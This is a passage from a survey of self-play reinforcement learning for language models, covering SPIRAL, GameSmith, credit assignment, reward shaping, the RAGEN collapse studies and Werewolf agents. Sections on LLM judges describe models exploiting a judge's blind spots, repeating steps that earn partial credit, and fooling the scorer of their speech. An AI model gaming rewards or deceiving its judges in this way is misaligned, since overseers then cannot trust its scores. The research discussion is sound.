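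$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

Suppose $f(x) = 1 - x$ and the pool holds two copies, one that the learner beats 90% of the time and one that it beats 40% of the time. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the learner plays 86% of its games against the harder opponent.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a pool of opponents is useful. A learner that starts by always playing rock and repeatedly switches to the best response to its current policy moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new policy beats the one before it, but after three updates the learner is as exploitable as it was at the start.

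Smaller updates don't solve this. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Against a copy of itself, the learner's average score is $s-p$ for rock, $r-s$ for paper and $p-r$ for scissors. Suppose each probability grows at a rate proportional to that score:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(s-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(r-s), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = s(p-r).$$

Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(rps) = (s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r) = 0,$$

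so the product $rps$ never changes. At the equilibrium it is 1/27. A learner that starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors has a product of 1/32, so it circles the equilibrium forever and never reaches it.

When self-play cycles from rock to paper to scissors, the average of the three policies does better than any one of them because it plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. George Brown's fictitious play, from 1951, uses this idea by having each player best-respond to the average of the other's past play. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages approach equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. Training against a pool of past copies roughly imitates fictitious play.

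The guarantee covers the average policy, but a training run ends with the latest one. Some methods therefore train a second network to imitate all the learner's past play. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can also damp the circling, though the policy then settles only near the equilibrium.

Chess and tic-tac-toe have equilibria that need no randomness, so the learner doesn't have to balance a mixture of strategies. It can still forget how to beat a style it no longer plays against. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), which used simulated badminton, later copies of the learner usually beat earlier ones, but some lost to older styles.

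A pool doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that a card-playing program won 43.5% of its games against a fixed rule-based player after training against its current copy, and 40.6% after training against a pool. Training against the current copy also worked better than training against the rule-based player itself. The training runs were short, and a pool may need longer to help. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which studied another card game, found that a learner meets few other styles once its pool fills with its own copies. Of the training recipes compared, the one that did worst against language models used a pool with no guaranteed share of outside opponents.

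Language models have the same problem. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a frozen copy of itself in a 50-round game between a seeker and a hider. The trained model scored about +27 per match against a simple program that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones, but about −1 against a program that reasons about its opponent's reasoning, and −11 against GPT-5.4. Its results also rose and fell during training, so the last version was not necessarily the best.

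### How SPIRAL trains both players

SPIRAL, the system that Liu and colleagues built, uses the plainest form of self-play. Each round of training works like this:

1. The software picks one of three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, or Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently.
2. One model plays both sides. The prompt says which player it is and what that player can see, and the model writes its reasoning and then a move.
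3. At the end, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. For each player, the software subtracts a baseline from the reward to get the advantage.
5. The model's weights change, and both players use the new weights in the next round.

The main runs had 400 updates with 128 samples each and took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors. They used no KL penalty.

The baseline has to be separate for each role. Because the two rewards always add up to zero, an average over both players is zero whatever happens, and subtracting it changes nothing. Suppose the first mover wins 70% of games and there are no draws. The average reward is $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$ for moving first and −0.4 for moving second. The advantages are then:

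| Role | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| Moving second | +1.4 | −0.6 |

A win from the harder seat counts more than twice as much as one from the easier seat. Without the baseline, all wins would count the same, and training would tend to reinforce whatever the model wrote as the first mover. In practice the expected rewards are unknown and change as the model learns, so SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and role:

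$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R.$$

When Liu and colleagues removed these baselines, the model stopped reasoning in writing. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to just a move, such as "bet". They place the collapse at various points between 100 and 200 updates. The model's mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, responses stayed at about 1,300–1,500 characters.

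Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of reasoning to noisy updates. Every token in a player's responses gets the same advantage, so an update can penalize good reasoning because the player had an unfavorable seat. These games are also small enough for the model to play tolerably without writing out its reasoning first. Once it mostly gives bare moves, its games contain little reasoning for a reward to reinforce, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls it back toward the reference model.

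Noise may not fully explain the effect, though. A baseline changes only the variability of the update, not its average direction. In the 70% example, the role baselines reduce the mean squared advantage from 1 to 0.84, which is a small change for such a large effect. If the first mover won 90% of games, that figure would fall to 0.36.

### SPIRAL's results

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. None of the training games contained such problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 records of winning play by Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, in the same games against itself. The table gives average scores.

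| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation on average for every model. Imitation improved Qwen3-4B-Base a little over half as much as self-play did. Self-play on only Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, brought that model to 43.4%.

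The runs against fixed opponents did worse than self-play. Training against random moves collapsed, while training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first and then levelled off. The model won none of its games against Gemini after 16 updates, 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. In self-play, its win rate against its own copy from 16 updates earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the opponent got stronger as the model improved. The games did stay even, but a model that cycled among strategies without improving overall could produce the same figures.

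Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *MARSHAL*, with clearer results. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert program became better at the game than one trained by self-play, scoring 88 when moving first, compared with 75 for the self-play model. In Connect Four, which neither had played in training, it scored 20 and the self-play model scored 31. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent scored zero in every other game. Such uniform zeros look more like a failure to produce valid moves than poor strategy.

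### From one word game to hundreds of generated games

Before SPIRAL, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) claimed that self-play improves reasoning. Its method, SPAG, trains models by self-play on a game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The defender wins by announcing the right word and loses by announcing a wrong one. A program can judge the game by searching the conversation for the word.

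In SPAG, the models first copied GPT-4's games and then went through three rounds of self-play. In each round they trained only on the winner's turns, because negative advantages had made training unstable. SPAG is therefore close to filtered imitation of the model's own wins. LLaMA-2-7B's average score on a set of reasoning benchmarks and a general knowledge test rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after it copied GPT-4, and to 52.6 after self-play. The self-play stage also mixed in general instruction data, and training on that data without self-play gave 51.2, so self-play accounts for about 1.4 points of the gain. Training on two guessing games without an adversary gave worse results than no training.

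MARSHAL added a cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi, alongside tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. It also calculated a separate advantage for each turn, equal to the reward from that turn onwards minus the average for that role. In Hanabi, where each correctly played card earns a point, this stops a late turn from getting credit for cards played earlier. Separate role averages mattered much less in Hanabi than in the other two games because both players receive the same reward.

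A model trained on only three or so games may learn those games instead of anything more general. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, therefore had language models write new games. Fixed code handles the rewards and what each player can see, and the language model supplies only the rules. A second model then programs the game independently from the written description, and the software rejects the game if the two programs ever produce different winners. This produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three and their variations made 336 versions.

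Having so many games causes a problem for SPIRAL's baselines. A running average that starts at zero needs many games to catch up. If the true average is 0.4, it will on average have reached only 0.09 after five games. GameSmith instead combines results from the current batch with a prediction from similar games:

$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the $K$ other games in the batch with the same rules and seat, $m$ is the prediction, and $\kappa$ sets how much the prediction counts. Each game appears five times in a batch, so $K = 4$, and with $\kappa = 4$ the average and the prediction count equally. If the other four games were three wins and a loss, $\bar{y}$ is 0.5. With a prediction of 0.1, the baseline is then 0.3 and a win counts as +0.7. GameSmith also subtracts an estimate of how good the position already was, so a win from an easy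 position counts for less.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train search programs, rather than the language model, on four board games. Software then replayed each line of play to check it and turned the searches into text giving the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. In the best training method, the language model wrote its own answer while a frozen copy, which could see the search record, supplied better probabilities for each next token. Like DAgger, this gives the learner advice on situations it reaches itself. The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%, compared with 30.3% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same records.

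### Do games teach general reasoning?

These improvements are large for training that used only games. But most of the largest ones come from base models, which are pretrained but have had little or no training in following instructions. A base model may be able to solve a problem and still score badly because its response is rambling or lacks a final answer that the grader can find.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before self-play training, fewer than the 24.5% that random moves won. In Pig Dice, a game outside the training set, its win rate rose from 0.2% to 97.6% after training on tic-tac-toe alone. Tic-tac-toe teaches little about dice, so most of that increase probably came from learning to give valid answers. The instruction-tuned version of the model also won 97.6% of its Pig Dice games without any self-play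 training.

A change of prompt or grading can also affect mathematics scores as much as training does. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, Liu and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base at 73.4%, while Molfetta and colleagues measured it at 56.4%. After training on board games, Molfetta and colleagues' model reached 74.0%, about the same as Liu and colleagues' score for the untrained model.

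MARSHAL started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason, and its average over seven benchmarks rose only from 60.7% to 62.8%. A rise from 39.8% to 52.0% on one benchmark, AQUA, accounts for 1.7 of those 2.1 points. The original Qwen3-4B scored over 80% on AQUA when several copies of it worked together, so its low score when working alone may reflect how it presented its answers more than what it could solve.

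GameSmith has the best controls. All of its fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B-Base learned from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. The table gives their averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Generated games, moves without reasoning | 28.8% |
| SPIRAL's three games, with reasoning | 60.6% |
| Logic, tracking and mathematics problems, with reasoning | 60.8% |
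| Generated games, with reasoning | 62.5% |
| Generated games, with reasoning, then self-play | 64.9% |

Li and colleagues used the version of the data without reasoning to test whether learning the answer format was enough. It clearly wasn't, but that data also taught the model to answer without thinking, which would hurt it on any hard problem. The row for ordinary problems is more informative because that data contains no games and brings nearly the same improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from copying how a stronger model reasons. More kinds of games did help, raising the average from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23. But about 1,000 game records were enough for nearly the full benefit, which is consistent with the model quickly picking up a general habit of reasoning.

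Self-play then added 2.4 points. With SPIRAL's baselines instead of GameSmith's, it added only 0.2 points. For the other three models that Li and colleagues trained, GameSmith's self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

Molfetta and colleagues included a similar control, replacing the search program with a simple rule-based player. Qwen3-4B-Base still improved from 24.1% to 33.9% in mathematics, so about four-fifths of the gain required no search. Search mattered more for playing games. In games outside the training set, the model won 45% of matches after learning from search and 35% after learning from the rule-based player.

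The choice of starting model matters even more. With written thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B went from 74.9% to 75.0% in mathematics after the same training, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 19.5% to 19.2%. In SPIRAL, too, base models gained 8–10 points, while the two models that had already been through further training gained 1–2. High starting scores can't fully explain these small or absent gains, because the two Llama models started low. In GameSmith, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct gained 4.8 points from generated games but 10.6 from ordinary problems, and SPIRAL's games slightly lowered its score.

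Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, describe SPAG's kind of training as "merely activating latent abilities in pre-trained models". They used self-play on mathematics itself, with one player defending a solution against a critic that points out a real mistake or invents one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still improved only from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500.

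*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) re-ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%, almost exactly the score Liu and colleagues reported after training. On AMC-23, a high-school competition, it fell from 50% to 45%, whereas the original study reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop is only two questions out of 40, and the original figures average 32 attempts per question. The re-run also used about 30 processor-hours, compared with 200 in the original, so it is a weak test of the full method.

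Their own explanation for uneven transfer is that a win rewards "King beats Queen" as much as it rewards listing the cases and calculating an expected value. So GPT-4 scored the reasoning in each game, and those scores adjusted the advantage:

$$A' = \varphi A + 0.2\,\psi.$$

The score $\varphi$ is higher for more abstract reasoning, and $\psi$ is positive when the reasoning develops from turn to turn. Multiplying by $\varphi$ gives abstract reasoning more weight in both wins and losses, so this makes such reasoning more common only if it also wins more often. The new method scored 76% on MATH500, 5 points above the SPIRAL re-run. However, its reward includes a stronger model's judgement, so the gain no longer comes from game results alone.

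So far, the evidence suggests that training on games brings modest gains. Small base models learn to write out their reasoning and finish with a usable answer, skills they could also learn from other data. Self-play seems to add a few points beyond that, without anyone having to write problems or check answers.

Some results suggest a more specific benefit for models that can already reason. MARSHAL's training helped more when models worked in groups than when a model worked alone. When several copies debated an answer, the average score rose from 72.5% to 76.0%, and when they collaborated, it rose from 79.1% to 82.2%. SPIRAL's training raised each of these scores by only about 1 point. Debating and collaborating resemble playing a game with someone, so skills from games may carry over to them more directly.

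*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL on 100 single-player games, without self-play, and tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems. The model scored 63.5%, higher than versions trained on mathematics or on code. Many of the test problems are puzzles with explicit rules, which are closer to the training games than competition mathematics problems are.

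## Sparse rewards, shortcuts and training collapse

In most self-play training, the only feedback is the result of each game. A game may include dozens of turns and thousands of tokens written by the model. Working out which of them deserve credit or blame for the result is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a school mathematics problem at 200–800 tokens in a single turn. A software repair task can take more than 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens.

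### One blunder in ten turns

Suppose a model plays nine good moves in a ten-turn game but loses because of a blunder on turn 7. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn the same advantage, so training makes the nine good moves less likely along with the blunder.

Over many games this corrects itself, but slowly. If a game lasts ten turns, any blunder loses, and the model blunders on 10% of its turns, it wins $0.9^{10} = 35\%$ of its games. After a good first move it wins 39%, so that move's average advantage (before GRPO rescales it) is only +0.04. In the other 61% of games with a good first move, the model loses to a later blunder, and training makes the good first move less likely. It takes about 630 games with a good first move before the average advantage is two standard errors above zero.

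### Dividing the credit

One remedy is a value network like PPO's, which estimates the chance of winning from each position. The credit for a turn is then the change in that estimate:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the actual result in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ after the last turn. In the example, an accurate network would put the chance of winning at $0.9^4 = 66\%$ before turn 7 and at zero after the blunder. The blunder gets −0.66, the six good moves before it get +0.04 to +0.07 each, and the three after it get zero, because the game was already lost.

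An accurate network is hard to train, and its errors lead to wrong credit. Zhang describes SWEET-RL, a method that makes the network's task easier by giving it information the player lacks, such as the correct answer. In poker, this could be the opponent's cards. The player never sees them, so it still learns a policy it can use in a real game.

Another remedy, from *RTPO* (2026), needs no second network. The software returns to the situation before a chosen turn, has the model respond several times, and plays each response out to the end. The history is identical, so the results can differ only because of the responses and what happens afterwards. With this method, a good response on turn 7 of the ten-turn game would win 73% of the time, and a blunder never would. In whole games, a good response on turn 7 wins only 39% of the time, because the game can also be lost on any of the other nine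 turns.

This works well for games because software can restore a position exactly, which is rarely possible on a live website. But it requires many extra playouts, and a model that plays the rest of the game badly will often lose even after a good response. In card games, a bad call may also happen to beat the cards the opponent holds in the restored deal, so the comparison has to cover many deals.

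A version that needs less compute relies on situations that recur on their own. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) scores an action by the share of games won after taking it in a given situation. This is practical in small games, but long conversations almost never repeat.

Some methods assign credit to individual words. In an example from *VETTA* (2026), the task was to look at a book under a lamp in a simulated household. The last turn got an advantage of 1.88, and an adjustment within the turn raised the advantage of the word "desklamp" to 2.30. Zhang's survey doesn't rank the methods, because the papers use different models, tasks and amounts of compute.

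### Rewards along the way

Designers can also add rewards during the game, but these can change which policy is best. Suppose a win at chess is worth 1, and the designer adds 0.1 for each point of captured material, counting a queen as 9 points. The player can either give checkmate at once or take the queen and then win 60% of the time. Checkmate earns 1, while taking the queen earns an average of $0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5$, so the policy that maximizes reward gives up a certain win.

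Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the extra reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards (1 if there is none). Over a game of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the total reward $G$ becomes

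$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The player can't affect the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, so if every finished game has zero potential, shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasises the condition that finished games have zero potential.

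In the chess example, let the potential be 0.1 times the player's lead in material, and suppose material is level at the start. Taking the queen still brings +0.9 immediately. When the game ends, the potential returns to zero, which subtracts 0.1 times whatever lead the player has by then. In total, checkmate is worth 1 and taking the queen 0.6, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in 1999. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other bonus of this general kind is safe in every environment, a converse that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the guarantee to games with several players, where potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but other bonuses can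 alter them.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast a model learns. If GRPO adds up the rewards in each rollout, potential-based shaping has no effect, because every rollout from the same start gets the same constant, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping helps only when each turn has its own advantage. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which a value network is trained to estimate. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from the results of rollouts that pass through the same state, and uses the differences between these potentials as credit for each turn.

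The engine rewards in chess training are also differences between two evaluations. But a model that trains on single positions receives only one such difference, and no later reward offsets it, so errors in the engine's evaluation can still change which move gets the highest reward.

### Penalties for illegal moves

An illegal move often forfeits the game, so a terminal reward already punishes it, but an immediate penalty shows the model which turn went wrong. The penalty isn't potential-based, but if some optimal policy makes no illegal moves, that policy stays optimal. Its score doesn't change, and the penalty can only lower the scores of other policies.

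A bonus for each legal move can reward a model more for prolonging a game than for winning it. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and each legal move 0.1, a model that wins in 10 moves earns 2 in total, while one that shuffles pieces for 60 moves and draws earns 6. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step favour longer play.

Even a safe penalty can encourage bad habits while the model is still weak. A model that often breaks the rules can reduce its penalties by losing quickly, or by choosing moves that are nearly always legal, like the edge-pawn pushes favoured by one of the chess models from Dionisopoulos and colleagues.

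Some reward for following the rules still seems necessary. When *ChessArena* rewarded only the engine's top moves, training collapsed quickly. Giving legal moves 20% of the reward prevented the collapse but produced no clear improvement. Training was stable only when the reward also covered the format of the answer. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) trained chess models to imitate individual grandmasters and rewarded only legality so that each model would keep its own style.

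Small rewards for intermediate steps can make a model less likely to finish its task, as an experiment outside games shows. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to repair software and gave it small rewards at each step, such as 0.1 for correct formatting. When they added these to the final reward, the share of tasks in which the model submitted its work fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 updates. When they counted the small rewards only if the final outcome met a threshold, the share rose to 93.8% after 75 updates. However, the share of problems the model solved stayed at 0.2%.

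### Scores from a language-model judge

No game engine can measure the quality of a speech in Werewolf, so researchers sometimes use another language model as a judge to score each turn. The model being trained can then receive rewards long before the game ends. Zhang describes a study by Wei and colleagues in which a program checked whatever it could and a judge scored the rest, which worked better than using either one for everything.

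A model can raise its score by learning the judge's preferences. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early solution steps known to earn partial credit. That paper's remedy was a penalty of 0.3 for such repetition, but the judge also had to detect it, so a model that can fool the judge may avoid the penalty too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model trained this way picks up the judge's blind spots and preferences in wording. The judge may give an invented argument the same score as a sound one.

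The simplest protection is to exclude the judge's score from the reward. In *RetroChessBench* (2026), a model has to construct a legal chess game that reaches a given position in an exact number of moves. A judge comments on the reasoning, but the reward comes from a program that checks the rules. A game of the wrong length earns no reward, though it can get 27.5% from the judge.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes using the judge's score as a potential instead. If a werewolf's speech raises the judge's estimate of its position from 0.5 to 0.9, the werewolf gains a reward of 0.4 at that point, but later deductions cancel the gain by the end of the game, so impressing the judge doesn't increase its total reward. This works only if training counts those deductions when it assigns credit to the speech. If each turn is credited only with its immediate reward,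 the model is still rewarded for fooling the judge.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. It can help a model find the policy that wins the most, but it can't train the model to speak honestly or reason soundly where doing so doesn't help it win. To train that, the designer has to change which policy is best and accept the risk that the model could fool the judge scoring its speech or reasoning.

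### RAGEN and the echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied how training breaks down when a model acts over several turns. They used four tasks:

- Bandit, a single choice between two options with names such as Teacher and Engineer, one of them riskier but more rewarding;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a box in a corner is stuck for good;
- Frozen Lake, a walk across a slippery grid where moves sometimes go astray;
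- WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to buy a product that fits a description.

The first three used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and WebShop used one with 3 billion. Each update used 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting points, with up to five turns per rollout.

On Bandit and Sokoban, success rose at first and then collapsed. PPO collapsed later than GRPO and reached higher scores, probably because its value network assigned credit more steadily. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the game's randomness made the value of a position too hard to estimate. Both methods worked on WebShop, where the model was already fairly good before training.

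Early in the Bandit runs, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the names might mean, but later it wrote nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap, in which training reinforces a form of reasoning that happened to earn reward, the model uses it more often, and the next round of training data contains more of it.

Average reward was a late sign of training collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among rollouts from the same start fell sharply at update 40, while average reward didn't collapse until about update 90. Erratic changes in entropy were another early sign, and sudden spikes in the size of the updates usually meant that the run would not recover. In Sokoban, however, the spread and the average fell together at around update 10, so the spread gave no early warning.

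Wang and colleagues countered the collapse mainly by training only on the starting points where results varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most varied 75% delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. This filtering helped GRPO less. They also removed the KL penalty and let probabilities rise further in each update. Collecting fresh rollouts for every update helped too.

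None of this preserved the model's reasoning, which shrank in Sokoban from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. Models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well on Sokoban as those trained to reason, and better on a version with new symbols (26% against 19%). Reasoning did help on Bandit with unfamiliar names, where models succeeded 100% of the time with it and 81% without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only success gives lucky trial and error the same score as sound reasoning.

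### Varied reasoning that ignores the position

In the follow-up study, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) revised the diagnosis. They found that entropy can stay high while the reasoning stops depending on the problem, which they call template collapse. For example, if a model picks at random among four stock paragraphs, whatever the position, its reasoning has an entropy of 2 bits, which looks healthy, but contains no information about the position.

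With $X$ as the problem and $Z$ as the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety of reasoning within one problem, which the usual entropy measures track. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is how much information the reasoning carries about which problem it answers. The mutual information is zero in the four-paragraph example.

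To estimate how closely a model's reasoning depends on the problem, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning after every problem in the batch. If the reasoning is most probable after its own problem, the two are connected. In a batch of 64 problems, stock reasoning would pass this test only 1.6% of the time. Across training runs, the best version of this measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures, so it is a better warning sign than entropy but still far from precise.

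Wang and colleagues' explanation is that when all rollouts from a problem get similar rewards, the reward gives little direction to the update, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus remain at full strength and push the same way whatever the problem is. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can make tiny chance differences count as much as large ones. The KL penalty can't explain every loss of reasoning, though, since Liu and colleagues saw a SPIRAL model stop reasoning without a KL penalty.

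Their remedy refines the earlier filter by keeping only the problems whose rewards vary most, enough of them to account for, say, 90% of the total variance. It therefore discards more problems when more are uninformative. With a 3-billion-parameter model and PPO, the best success rate in Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. Another table reports 15.6% and 23.6% for what appears to be much the same comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With GRPO, performance on Frozen Lake fell slightly.

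A more direct test supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues ranked the Sokoban problems by how much their rewards varied, then trained separate models on different quarters of the ranking. The model trained on the quarter with the most varied rewards reached 21.1%, and the one trained on the quarter with the least varied rewards reached 11.0%.

The filter relies on varied rewards reflecting better and worse play. When Wang and colleagues made Frozen Lake highly random, the filter's advantage disappeared. Poker could cause the same problem, because the cards alone make results vary widely. All their experiments used a single player, so the effect of a changing opponent is unknown.

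### Reasoning or matching patterns?

If training can raise scores while reasoning gets worse, a good score doesn't show how a model chooses its moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) examined this in tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on single moves and rewarded correct format, a legal move and the best move equally.

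The training carried over to whole games. The original model forfeited 121 of 160 games through illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained model forfeited none of 154. In completed games, 77% of the trained model's moves were optimal. It drew all 16 games against one of the smaller commercial models but lost 84 games in total, all to stronger models.

Most of the improvement may come from learning which moves are legal. When Nagar and Tan forced the original model to use the right format, it found the best move only 8% of the time, compared with 76% after training, so they conclude that format doesn't explain the gain. But the original model's moves were legal only about 12% of the time in a similar test, so it had little chance of finding the best one. A fairer baseline is a player that picks legal moves at random. In positions with at least five legal moves, that player finds a best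 move 39% of the time and the trained model does so 64% of the time, so the model learned something beyond the rules.

The model had not simply memorised positions, since its accuracy was 77% on positions left out of training and 79% on those included. When Nagar and Tan also left out every rotation and reflection of the test positions, the figures were 72% and 73%.

Yet when two boards were rotations or reflections of each other, the model's moves corresponded only about 57% of the time. Where each board had just one best move, the model scored 60–63%, while a player that understood the symmetry would score 100%. Its accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a text drawing instead of describing it in words.

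Nagar and Tan then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts about the position from the model's internal activations. The probes identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed perfectly, both before and after the model's training. For the strategic situation, such as having to block a threat, they scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers but did not make strategy any easier to read.

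A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. They took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations near the end of the network with those from the other. The model then gave the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Replacing activations in the middle layers had no effect. So the choice of move depends on the board, but not directly on the middle-layer features that training had reorganised.

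The written reasoning was often wrong even when the move was right. In one answer, the model described two O pieces and a single empty square. Both details were false, but it still chose an optimal move.

Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to make more use of what the prompt already states rather than to reason about strategy. The symmetry and drawing tests support at least part of this conclusion, since they show that the model's skill depends heavily on how a position is presented. The probes are weaker evidence because they read the activations just before the model starts writing, so they would miss any lookahead in the written reasoning. A more direct test would be to edit that reasoning and see whether the move changes, as Shen and colleagues did in chess.

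## Whether winning is enough of a reward in hidden-role games

A villager in Werewolf can reason well and lose because a teammate votes badly, or guess wildly and win because a werewolf makes a mistake. A terminal reward for winning doesn't separate good play from luck, and two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how much that matters. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2026) found that learning from wins alone was unstable across six hidden-role games, while rewards for working out roles or influencing votes worked better. A month later, He and colleagues reported that rewarding wins raised Qwen3-4B from 57% after supervised fine-tuning to 81% on three training games, and from 40% to 54% on three held-out games.

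Most earlier systems for hidden-role games didn't train a language model with winning as the only reward. Their designers had each run into an obstacle, and their solutions help explain the later disagreement over whether that reward is enough.

### Choosing among a model's own suggestions

The first obstacle was the models' bias toward certain actions. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. It correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random, but its choices clearly favoured rock. In a seven-player version of Werewolf, a prompted model playing a werewolf tended to kill Player 0 on the first night. A Doctor, who can protect one player each night, could exploit this by always protecting Player 0.

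Their solution kept the language model's weights fixed. The model wrote several different candidate actions, and a small separate network learned by RL to choose among them. A win was worth 100 points and a loss −100, with small extra rewards such as 5 points for a successful kill and 1 for voting for a werewolf. The network was first trained by behaviour cloning, then by playing with past copies of itself and with models prompted to follow set styles, such as "quiet follower".

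When the network chose among the language model's candidate actions, the villagers won 30% of games against the full system. When the language model chose among them itself, the villagers won 23%, about the same as when it wrote only one action (22%). Writing several candidates therefore helped only when the network made the choice. In games with six people, the system won 52% overall, the same as a person in that seat.

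The network could only choose among speeches that the frozen model thought of. Much the same team tackled this second obstacle with latent space policy optimization (LSPO), which Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, describe. It repeats these steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays 1,000 games against itself and writes three possible speeches each time it has to speak.
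2. Software groups similar speeches, at first into three groups for werewolves and two for each other role. Each group counts as one strategy, such as claiming to be the Seer.
3. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm best known from poker, works out how often to use each strategy.
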